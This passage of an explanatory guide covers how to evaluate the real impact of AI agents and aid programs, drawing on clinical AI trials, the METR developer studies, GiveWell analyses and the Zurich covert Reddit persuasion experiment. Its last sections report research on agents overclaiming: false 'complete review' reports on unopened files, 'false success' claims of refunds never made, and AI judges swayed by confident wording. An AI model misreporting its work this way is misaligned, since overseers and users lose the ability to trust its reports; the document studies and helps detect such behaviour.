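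*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits and found that clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care. The patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the team came from Penda and OpenAI.

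*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial by a mostly different group of researchers, with treatment failure in patients as its main outcome. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered some other harm, such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which group it came from. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other.

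The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The most likely reason for the reversal is a chance imbalance. The trial randomised officers, and this spread the clinics unevenly between the groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the other group's, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, without mentioning the higher raw rate.

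The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%, but few tools of any kind halve that rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The tool did improve the records. The physicians who reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits were clearly more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool.

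One of Penda's clinical officers, Vyonne Njeri, credits the tool with prompting her to listen to a four-month-old boy's heart. She heard a murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Her account is good evidence that the tool helped that child, but we can't tell from it how often such cases occur or how often an alert misleads a clinician.

An inconclusive trial can still inform a decision. The researchers' central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If the estimate is right, each failure avoided costs about $8 in model fees.

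### Spillovers

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool with one patient could use it with the next, who might be in the control group. This would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. However, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information. To compensate, the researchers planned for 1.5 times as many patients.

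The benefits agent has the same problem if the people it serves pass on its advice to neighbors on the waiting list. The list's 38% would then include some people the agent helped indirectly, so the agent's true impact would be larger than 16.

Limited places cause the opposite error. Suppose the agent counts approved applications, and the county can approve only 168 this month. In the trial, there are 92 approvals among the people served and 76 among those waiting. Without the agent, each group would have had about 84, for the same total. The agent has only moved its own users up the queue, but comparing the two groups makes it look as if it added 16 approvals. An evaluator can detect this by randomising whole counties and comparing the total approvals in each, though few agents serve enough counties for a precise answer.

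### Early looks and extra outcomes

An agent can recalculate its results after every new reply, which makes it easy to stop the trial when the result happens to look good. If the help has no effect and the agent tests the result only once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, and with twenty tests to about 25%. The simplest protection is to fix the number of people in advance and ignore the result until the trial reaches that number. An agent that has to look earlier can use a stricter threshold, such as about 1.6% at each of five tests.

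Possible harm to people is a separate reason to stop a trial early. In the Penda trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study, but the researchers set no rule for stopping early because of success.

Extra outcomes also produce false alarms (see the section on choosing an outcome). A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues made about a dozen secondary comparisons without this correction. In one, officers with the tool identified fewer patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes. If the tool had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 2.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the tool had recognized some of those patients as already diabetic. That may be right, but the corrected threshold for a dozen comparisons is about 0.4%. The improvement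 in the notes easily meets that threshold, but the diabetes result does not.

Dividing people into subgroups multiplies the comparisons in the same way, but an agent that never does so can miss serious harm. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes another Kenyan trial, in which researchers tested a GPT-4 assistant with small business owners. According to Columbia Business School, half of the 640 owners received the assistant through WhatsApp and the other half received ordinary training guides. The paper reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those with stronger businesses may have gained more than 15%.

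Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying more advertising. This is a plausible explanation for the split, which makes the split more credible. An agent that finds such a split should name the subgroup in its next plan and test whether the split holds among new users. Meanwhile, it should take more care with the people it may be harming.

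### Developers who felt faster

The best-known trial of AI tools found a gap between what people felt and what researchers measured. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the programmers first listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without getting more work done. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, the researchers could measure how long each one took.

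The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI were, again by chance, slightly harder. The researchers could correct for this because the developers had estimated each task's length before the draw. An agent should likewise record a baseline for everyone on its list, such as how much of the form each applicant has already filled in.

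The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is now dated. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these results unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. It believes that AI was speeding developers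 up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial provides little evidence of how much.

A lottery makes groups comparable only among those who enter it and stay. The benefits agent could lose its comparison in the same way if it can reach everyone it served but only 140 of the 200 people who waited, because the other 60 have given up on the application and stopped answering. The waiting list's completion rate would appear to be 76 ÷ 140, or 54%, and the agent's help would seem to have done harm.

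### The 39-person study

In September 2025, AI Village's organizers gave their agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a summary written by an AI model, the agents planned 18 experimental conditions and calculated that they needed 126 participants, seven per condition. They spent the first four days on the design, until an organizer told them to start running something they could carry out with a computer and the internet.

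Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that the agents eventually recruited 39 people, mainly through emails and a Twitter post by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude Opus 4.1 had left the experimental conditions out of the survey it wrote, so everyone answered the same questions and there were no groups to compare. The agents discovered this only when they exported the data.

The survey did ask for the last digit of each person's birth year, which the agents had meant to use to assign people to conditions. This would have been a poor substitute for a random draw because many of the respondents were between 25 and 34. Within a ten-year range, each digit corresponds to a single birth year, so comparing digits would have meant comparing ages. Tossing a coin to decide which of two versions of the survey each person saw would have given the agents a real experiment, though a weak one. With about 20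 people in each group, they could have reliably detected only a very large difference, such as 27% of one group trusting the advice and 73% of the other.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sign-up form promised participants things the agents could not deliver, and a survey by GPT-5, which it never sent to anyone, falsely mentioned payment and an ethics review board. The agents had no budget or ethics approval, and they could not keep answers confidential because the Village is public. The organizers had to point this out before the agents removed the promise and warned participants that anyone could read their responses. Real consent forms usually contain such assurances, which may be why the models wrote them. People who agree because of a false promise have not given informed consent, even if the agent meant no harm.

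### Consent

Researchers from the University of Zurich went further and ran an AI experiment without asking for consent. They spent months posting comments written by AI models on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling the users or moderators. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, report that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used another model to guess each target's age, ethnicity and politics from old posts, to make the comments more persuasive. The ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to these personalized ones without consulting it again.

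The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal, and the researchers later decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its users no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Comparing users who received AI comments with users who did not would miss this loss of trust, because it affects both groups.

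Their concern about disclosure was reasonable, since people do argue differently with a machine. But participants can agree to a study without knowing which group they are in. The Penda patients signed a form explaining that clinicians would use an AI tool, and nobody told them whether their own clinician used it. About 3% of eligible patients declined (322 of 10,913). The Reddit moderators say they would have refused, which was a reason to find another method. They point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum.

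The news site 404 Media found that the researchers had falsely told the model in their prompt that users "have provided informed consent". An agent that receives such an assurance should ask to see the consent form and the approval before it experiments on anyone.

For the benefits lottery, the agent should tell all 400 people that it is serving them in random order, when the second group will get its turn, and that it plans to compare the results. Anyone should be able to opt out of the study without losing their place in the queue. Fewer safeguards are needed when the agent tests two honest versions of a reminder on people who have asked for reminders, because it would have been acceptable to send either version to everyone.

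### Deaton and Cartwright's objections

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on RCTs*, argue that even an honest, well-run trial deserves less trust than it usually gets. They don't oppose trials, but they reject the common view that trials rank above all other evidence. One reason is that an unbiased estimate is right only on average, so the result of a single trial can still be wrong. They compare it to an archer who always misses, half the time by two feet to the right and half the time by two feet to the left. Penda's uneven clinics and METR's harder tasks are mild cases of this problem. Randomising also can't prevent problems that arise after assignment, such as more people dropping out of one group than the other.

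Several commentators replied that the alternatives are worse. Etsuji Suzuki and Tyler VanderWeele wrote that other methods have all the same problems "plus problems of their own". The economist Guido Imbens (2018, in *Comments On*) wrote that empirical economics became much more credible than it was before the mid-1980s because the field turned to experiments and to careful thinking about cause and effect.

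Deaton and Cartwright answer that each study has to be judged on its merits, and that some good evidence doesn't involve comparing groups at all. The Village's poverty goal supports them. Nobody needed a lottery to establish that the benefits screener had no impact, because nobody had used it. But Imbens and the others have the stronger argument for questions like "how many of these 92 people would have finished anyway?" Too many unknown causes affect whether a person completes a form, and a lottery accounts for them without anyone having to list them.

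Their other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a trial shows what happened to the people in it, and applying the result to anyone else requires knowledge that the trial doesn't supply. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees, and on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2018) he criticizes papers that report one rigorous comparison and then present stories as if the same rigor supported them. Effects can also change with scale. In Deaton and Cartwright's example, a farmer who gets fertilizer grows more cocoa and earns more, but if every farmer gets it, the price of cocoa may fall so far that they all earn less.

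An agent can be fairly confident in using its result to decide whether to keep serving the same county, since next month's applicants will probably resemble this month's. It has much less reason to expect the same 8 points in another state, where the form and caseworkers are different. The treatment also changes whenever a developer replaces the model behind the agent. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably reason better than GPT-4o. While the queue lasts, the agent can keep running a smaller lottery in which one applicant in ten waits a month, and start a new comparison each time the model changes.

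## Estimating impact without randomisation

An agent can run a lottery only if it can leave some people or places out for a while. An agent that persuades a county to text a reminder to everyone with an unfinished benefits application has nobody to leave out, and an agent that advises a government ministry has only one case. In other projects, the operator thinks of evaluation only after the work is over. In all these situations, the agent has to find a comparison that already exists.

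HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book* tells UK officials how to evaluate policies, and a supplement, *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), covers AI systems such as chatbots on government websites. The supplement advises evaluators to explore an experiment first. If everyone already has access to a tool, it suggests choosing at random whom to encourage to use it. If an experiment isn't feasible, evaluators can turn to "quasi-experimental" methods, which use statistics to build a comparison group without randomisation. For complex cases they can use theory-based methods, which test an explanation against many sources of evidence but don't give a precise size for the effect. The guidance is for public services, but the same order makes sense for autonomous agents.

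Non-randomised comparisons are vulnerable to confounding, where something affects both who gets the help and how they fare. *Selecting among counterfactual methods to evaluate conservation interventions* (O'Garra, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of protected forests. Governments often protect remote land, where people would have cut down fewer trees anyway, so a simple comparison with other forests makes protection look more effective than it is. The methods below deal with this problem in different ways.

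### Comparing over time

The simplest estimate compares the outcome before the agent acted with the outcome afterward. In the county with the reminders, 40% of people who started an application between January and March finished it, and 52% did between April and June. (These figures are invented.) Attributing all 12 percentage points to the reminders assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed at 40%, which is seldom a safe assumption. The county may have hired more caseworkers in April. The first quarter may also have been unusually bad, since people often ask for help after a bad quarter, and better quarters tend to follow bad ones even if nobody intervenes.

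With a longer record, such as three years of monthly rates, the agent can project the earlier trend and seasonal pattern forward and compare the projection with what happened. Evaluators call this an interrupted time series. It needs no second county, but it still fails if something else changed in the month the agent acted.

Difference-in-differences uses a second county to estimate what else changed:

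| | January–March | April–June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with reminders | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Neighboring county without reminders | 38% | 45% | +7 points |

The estimated effect is (52 − 40) − (45 − 38) = 5 points. The counties don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that their rates would have risen by the same amount without the reminders. The agent can't observe that, but it can check whether the two rates changed by similar amounts in earlier quarters. It can also run the same calculation on two quarters before the reminders began, when the true effect was zero. If the result for those quarters is 4 points, an estimate of 5 is weak evidence that the reminders worked.

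The method gives a wrong estimate if a factory closes in one of the counties in May, or if the neighboring county copies the idea, which would hide part of the effect. Having many applicants doesn't prevent these errors, because 50,000 people in two counties still provide only two counties to compare. A margin of error calculated as if all those people were independent will be far too narrow.

When no single county is a good match, a weighted average of several may be. If a third county had a rate of 43% in the first quarter, weighting the neighboring county at 60% and the third at 40% gives 0.6 × 38 + 0.4 × 43 = 40%, the same as the county with the reminders. If the third county then rises to 54%, the weighted average becomes 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 54 = 48.6%, and the estimated effect falls to 3.4 points. This method, called "synthetic control", assumes that a mixture that tracked the county in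 the past would have continued to do so. It needs a long history, because some mixture will match almost any county for a single quarter. It fails if a separate event changes the rate in one of the counties in the mixture, or if no mixture fits, as may happen with the largest county in a state. To judge whether 3.4 points is unusual, the agent can repeat the calculation for each county that sent no reminders. If 6 out of 20 show a gap at least that large, the reminders may have had no effect.

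### Cut-offs and accidents

A rule with a cut-off allows a comparison within one county. If the county texts only people who earn less than $20,000, someone earning $19,900 gets a reminder and someone earning $20,100 doesn't, although they are otherwise much alike. A regression discontinuity design tests for a jump in the completion rate at the cut-off. It assumes that nothing else changes at $20,000 and that people can't choose which side they fall on. The first assumption fails if another benefit has the same income limit, and the second fails if applicants know the limit and adjust what they report. If the agent itself scores people's needs, it could also break the second assumption by scoring the most promising applicants just high enough to qualify, so the operator should save the scores before the agent learns the cut-off. Even if both assumptions hold, the result applies only to people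 near the cut-off.

In a natural experiment, an outside event decides who gets help. Agent outages will create some of these. If an outage prevents an agent from answering anyone on a Tuesday, the operator can compare the people who wrote that day with those who wrote on Monday and Wednesday. This works only if the outage was unrelated to who was writing. If the system crashed because thousands of people wrote on the day of a deadline, the people who wrote that day were probably less organized than the others.

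### Malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing lookbacks, which compare what a grant achieved with what GiveWell had predicted. One of the most thorough lookbacks relies on a natural experiment to assess a 2023 grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

The DRC's 26 provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, and parents don't plan births around them. Steven Brownstone, who did the analysis, explained on GiveWell's podcast that one child in a village may be born a little after a campaign and another a little before it. The first has a new net from birth, while the second spends its first months with an old net or none. Brownstone used a national survey from 2023 and 2024, which asked women about their children's births and deaths, to compare the risk of death with and without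 a recent campaign. He counted children born before a campaign as protected from its date onward. Because the comparison is within provinces, lasting differences between provinces in poverty or malaria don't distort it.

The DRC suits this method because most of its nets come from campaigns and wear out quickly. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026), more than 80% of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% after two years, and about 20% after three.

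Brownstone estimated that the campaigns lowered children's risk of dying from any cause by 27%. GiveWell now usually gives this figure as about 25%. He put the 95% interval at 8% to 32%, but he may have misspoken. An interval from this kind of model is normally roughly symmetric around the estimate on a logarithmic scale, which would put the upper end near 42%.

A different version of the analysis found a smaller effect. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that in rural areas with more malaria, children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality than those born just before. That is a fall of 1.3 percentage points, but the interval runs from a fall of 2.8 to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone doesn't rule out zero effect. A joint test of all the groups born after a campaign gave stronger evidence of an effect (p = 0.021).

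The smaller figure is also more plausible. GiveWell's model predicts that nets prevent 28% of malaria deaths in the first year, and malaria may cause up to half of all child deaths in these areas. Total deaths should therefore fall by at most 0.28 × 0.50, or 14%. For total deaths to fall by 27%, nets would have to prevent more than half of all malaria deaths. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar for donors, a program director called the 25% very close to what GiveWell had expected, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

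An earlier study with the same basic design supports the conclusion that the campaigns save lives. Dolan, BenYishay and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of an insecticide treated bednet campaign on all-cause child mortality*, used surveys covering 52,656 children in the DRC. They found 41% lower mortality in rural areas with above-average malaria risk (3.7 points, interval 1.3 to 6.0) and no detectable effect in areas with less malaria. Another cause, such as better clinics, would probably have lowered mortality in both kinds of area.

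An AI agent can do much of this work. Brownstone used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to merge the data and write the statistical code, and thought that a year earlier he couldn't have finished in the time available. But trying many versions of an analysis produces false alarms, just as testing extra outcomes does, and Brownstone said of the early stages, "I just kept running regressions." An agent should report every version it runs. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to replicate the analysis and plans to submit it for peer review, but it had already used the results to support a $276 million grant in May 2026.

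GiveWell also paid for interviews in five provinces, with people ranging from health administrators to village mothers. The interviewers heard about fraud, favoritism and nets that people had turned into log rafts. GiveWell had already assumed that some nets would be wasted, and judged the problems to be about as large as it had expected.

This natural experiment measures the effect of the campaigns without subtracting what other funders would have achieved anyway. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026), the new grant will pay for 92 million nets but add only about 46 million to the number people would otherwise receive. The main reason is that the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would have bought some nets itself and will now spend its money on delivering GiveWell's.

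### A pneumonia drug in Tanzania

GiveWell could compare 26 provinces when it studied the campaigns, but its work with the Tanzanian government covered only one country. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell gave the nonprofit Results for Development (R4D) three grants totalling about $13 million. R4D first bought amoxicillin-DT, a dispersible tablet for childhood pneumonia, and later focused on helping the health ministry forecast demand and buy the drug itself. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), the share of government health facilities with the tablets in stock rose from 48% in March 2017 to 90% in March 2022. By 2024 the government was paying for all of the tablets with money it had raised.

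The government had asked for this help because it already wanted to increase the supply, so it might have achieved some of the increase alone. GiveWell also lacked a true baseline because the first shipment had arrived in December 2016, three months before the first survey. GiveWell thought it would be wrong to delay a scarce medicine just to measure the shortage.

As an indirect test, GiveWell had the surveyors check other medicines that the grants did not target. If a better supply system or a bigger health budget caused the increase, stocks of those medicines should have risen too. The test is a form of difference-in-differences, with medicines in place of counties. From 2020 the surveyors phoned facilities instead of visiting them, so staff could have exaggerated their stocks, but the comparison cancels out the exaggeration if it was equal for every medicine.

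The surveys covered most of the other medicines only from May 2020. The last column subtracts each one's change from the 10-point rise in amoxicillin-DT:

| Medicine | In stock, May 2020 | In stock, March 2022 | Implied effect on amoxicillin-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin-DT (targeted) | 80% | 90% | |
| Zinc and rehydration salts | 69% | 59% | +20 points |
| Benzylpenicillin | 84% | 90% | +4 points |
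| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | −4 points |
| Co-trimoxazole | 70% | 92% | −12 points |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | −27 points |

The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison. R4D suggested combined packs of zinc and rehydration salts because they had lost their outside funding at the same time as amoxicillin-DT, when a UNICEF contract ended in 2016. That is a good reason, but the packs are also the most favorable comparison in the table, and GiveWell admits it should have chosen a comparison before seeing the data. The government also had less reason to keep the packs in stock, because it could replace them with separate zinc tablets and salts.

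The starting date matters as well. Most of the rise in amoxicillin-DT availability came before May 2020, while R4D was buying the tablets. Between March 2017 and May 2020, availability rose by 32 percentage points, while that of co-trimoxazole, another antibiotic, fell by 3. This is better evidence for the grants than anything in the table, but it supports the purchases more than the later advice. However, amoxicillin-DT started at 48% during a shortage, so it had more room to recover than co-trimoxazole, which started at 73%.

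GiveWell assumed that stocks would have risen more slowly without R4D, and credited the grants with the extra increase. Its best guess is that the grants were 9 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 2 and 13 times. An agent in a similar position should report a range at least that wide. It should also state in its registered plan which comparison it will use and why.

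### Explaining a single case

GiveWell had another kind of evidence from Tanzania. The ministry had forecast demand from the amount of the drug clinics handed out, but clinics that ran out had none to hand out, so every shortage lowered the next forecast. R4D helped add estimates of population and pneumonia rates, and the forecast rose by 35%. The official in charge confirmed R4D's help when GiveWell interviewed him without R4D in the room. This evidence shows a specific obstacle that R4D removed, which a comparison of stock levels can't do. Still, GiveWell (2026) notes in a review of five such programs that officials may feel pressure to speak well of the organizations that help them. The old and new forecasts, with dates, and the purchase orders that followed them would be stronger evidence.

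Two related methods make this kind of reasoning more systematic. In contribution analysis, an evaluator writes out the theory of change, gathers evidence for each link, and considers what else could have produced the result. In process tracing, the evaluator examines the sequence of events within one case and looks for evidence that fits one explanation but not competing explanations.

Imagine that an agent sends a city council a proposal in May to accept benefits applications by phone, and the council adopts the idea in July. The agent should list the rival explanations and ask what each predicts that the others do not:

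| Explanation | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| The agent's proposal persuaded the council | An unusual detail from the proposal appears in the council's first draft |
| Council staff were already planning the change | A draft or budget line dates from before May |
| A local charity campaigned for it | The council's records show earlier meetings with the charity on the subject |
| The state required it | A state notice sets a deadline, and other cities make the same change that summer |

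The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the others. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the agent mattered ÷ chance if it did not).

Suppose an agent starts with a 20% chance that its proposal mattered, or odds of 0.25. A polite thank-you letter might have a 90% chance of arriving if the proposal mattered and a 60% chance if it didn't. The letter raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a probability of 27%. A copied detail might have a 60% chance of appearing if the proposal mattered and only a 3% chance otherwise. That would raise the odds to 0.25 × 20 = 5, or 83%. The percentages are guesses, but writing them down helps keep the agent from treating the letter as proof.

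Even the copied detail doesn't show that the council would otherwise have done nothing. Its staff might have written their own version in September, in which case the agent gained the city two months of phone applications. A finding that an agent contributed to a result is therefore weaker than an estimate of its impact. O'Garra and colleagues observe that some qualitative methods try to rule out other explanations, while others mainly trace patterns that might reflect a cause. An agent that has only the second kind of evidence should write "we contributed" and not give a number for its impact.

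### Simulating the missing outcome

As a shortcut, the agent could describe each person to a language model and have it predict what that person would have done without help. The model can simulate both the outcome with help, Y(1), and the outcome without it, Y(0), whereas only one of the two can be observed for a real person.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) tested how well this works by simulating experiments whose results they already knew. They took 67 comparisons from past marketing tests, in which Amazon had randomly shown customers different versions of an advertisement and counted clicks. For each comparison, they gave a general-purpose model the profiles of 1,000 customers from the real test and asked whether each customer would click on each version.

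The simulations predicted the direction of the effect correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much worse at estimating its size. The simulated customers reacted too strongly, and the average error was several times as large as a typical real effect. When the researchers sorted the results into "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", the simulations matched the real tests 41% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the standard error was 6 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

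The researchers then corrected the simulations using the same customers' real behavior before each test. In 16 tests, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, after allowing for noise in the real results. Most of the real effects were tiny, so any correction that shrinks the predictions toward zero will reduce the error a great deal, even if it does not improve the model's judgment of which advertisement is better.

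An agent that used such a simulation to evaluate itself would probably overestimate its impact. If simulated applicants respond to a reminder three times as strongly as real ones, the simulation will show an effect of 15 points when the true effect is 5. Correcting the error requires records of how the same people behaved earlier, and an agent that has advised only one ministry, once, doesn't have them. Simulations are more useful before the agent acts, for example to discard the weakest of ten draft reminders before testing the rest on real people. Hut and Masoero suggest a similar use, but warn that it could screen out ideas that would help people whom the model represents poorly.

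### Searching for a better estimator

AI can also help choose the statistical method. In *InferenceEvolve*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) had language models write programs that estimate causal effects and revise them for up to 100 rounds, keeping a varied set of the best programs. They scored the programs on datasets with simulated outcomes, where the true effects are known, and held back some of the data for a final test. On data from a 2022 competition, none of the 58 human entries beat their best program on both the accuracy of estimates and the reliability of uncertainty intervals.

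The true effects are unknown in real data, so Wang and colleagues also built substitute scores from observed data alone. Programs selected this way also did well when the researchers checked them against the simulated true effects. But the substitute scores depend on the data including every important confounder. If people with a caseworker are more likely both to use an agent and to finish their forms anyway, and nobody recorded who had a caseworker, all the programs will tend to overestimate the agent's effect, and the one with the best score may be as wrong as the rest.

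To keep an agent from picking the method that makes its impact look best, the operator can have it choose using last year's data, before it started work. The operator secretly adds a known effect to that data, such as 5 extra completions per hundred people in one county, and keeps the method whose estimate comes closest to it. This tests whether the method can recover an effect of that size, but it can't show whether the records leave out something like the caseworkers.

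## Checking the agent's account of its results

The estimate from the benefits lottery depended on a count of 92 people who completed an application after the agent helped them. If the agent supplied that count, somebody has to check it. An error in the count causes a proportionally larger error in the estimated impact, because impact is the difference between two counts. The waiting list had 76 completions, so the agent's estimated impact was 16. If 16 of the 92 completions never happened, the agent's count was about a fifth too high and its true impact was zero.

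It makes sense to check whether the agent did the work before asking whether anything changed. If the agent didn't do the work, the work can't have helped anyone, and this is easy to check because an agent's actions leave records.

### Unopened files

An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do. To measure overclaiming, Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing a billing service for security flaws. The files for each job fit within every model's context window, so no agent lacked room to read them. Eleven models did every job 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, leaving 1,140 runs in total.

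A program then searched the record of each run for lines of text that appeared in only one file, and counted a file as opened if even one of those lines had reached the agent. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. The final reports were misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. About 53% falsely claimed a complete review, and about 27% didn't mention the unopened files. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so a reader could learn little from the claim.

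The researchers had planted defects in the files to test whether skipping files mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Some of that gap may reflect the difficulty of the jobs, since agents skipped more files on some jobs than on others. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects (77%), but their readers knew that the files still needed checking.

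Adding more agents did not solve the problem. In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are helpers that the main agent can start and direct. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file, but when they left some unopened, between 83% and 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. Training has not solved the problem either. OpenAI had tried to reduce o3's false claims by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 94% of the reviews they left incomplete.

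These rates don't apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. But an open-ended goal such as reducing poverty involves much long, tedious work that nobody expects to check, which is where an agent can most easily skip something.

### Claims against the database

When an agent claims to have changed something in a computer system, such as by issuing a refund or making a booking, an evaluator can check the claim without reading the agent's record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzes 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents built on eight model families. A program had already compared the database at the end of each conversation with the changes the customer needed. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these cases, the agent told the customer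 it had done what they asked, for example that it had processed a refund when the database contained none. Advani calls this "false success".

False successes made up between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail conversations. Agents succeeded in most of these conversations, though, with about 600 false successes and 4,538 real ones. If every real success also ended with the agent saying it had finished, an operator who believed all such statements would have been wrong about 12% of the time. At that rate, 11 of the benefits agent's 92 completions would be false, which would reduce its impact from 16 to 5.

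In telephone support, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customers could check their own phones, which may have made the agents less likely to claim success falsely. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because customers could check results in only one industry, which produced just 15 false successes. Something else about phone repairs could explain the low rate.

Agents also misreported failures when they reported to a machine. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with email, payment and music apps, agents ended by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs by the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", and found that the agents had written "success" in 75.8% of them. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, so the exact figure is out of date.

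### AI judges

Operators often ask another AI model to read an agent's record and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service conversations, using five prompts. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when it had a full description of what the task required.

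The judges seem to have given credit for confidence. Advani compared their ratings of false successes with their ratings of honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not do the task. The agent had failed in both kinds of conversation, so a good judge would rate them about equally. But the three judges in this comparison rated conversations with confident language as more complete, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

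Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this is a poor measure of their ability because all the runs in that test had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5.

A much simpler program, which looked for words and phrases that tend to accompany false success, did better on the customer-service conversations. When it could flag 10% of the conversations for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the program's flags were false alarms. The comparison favors the program because it had learned from labeled examples and the judges had not. The program also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Newer models may make better judges than the five Advani tried, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini.

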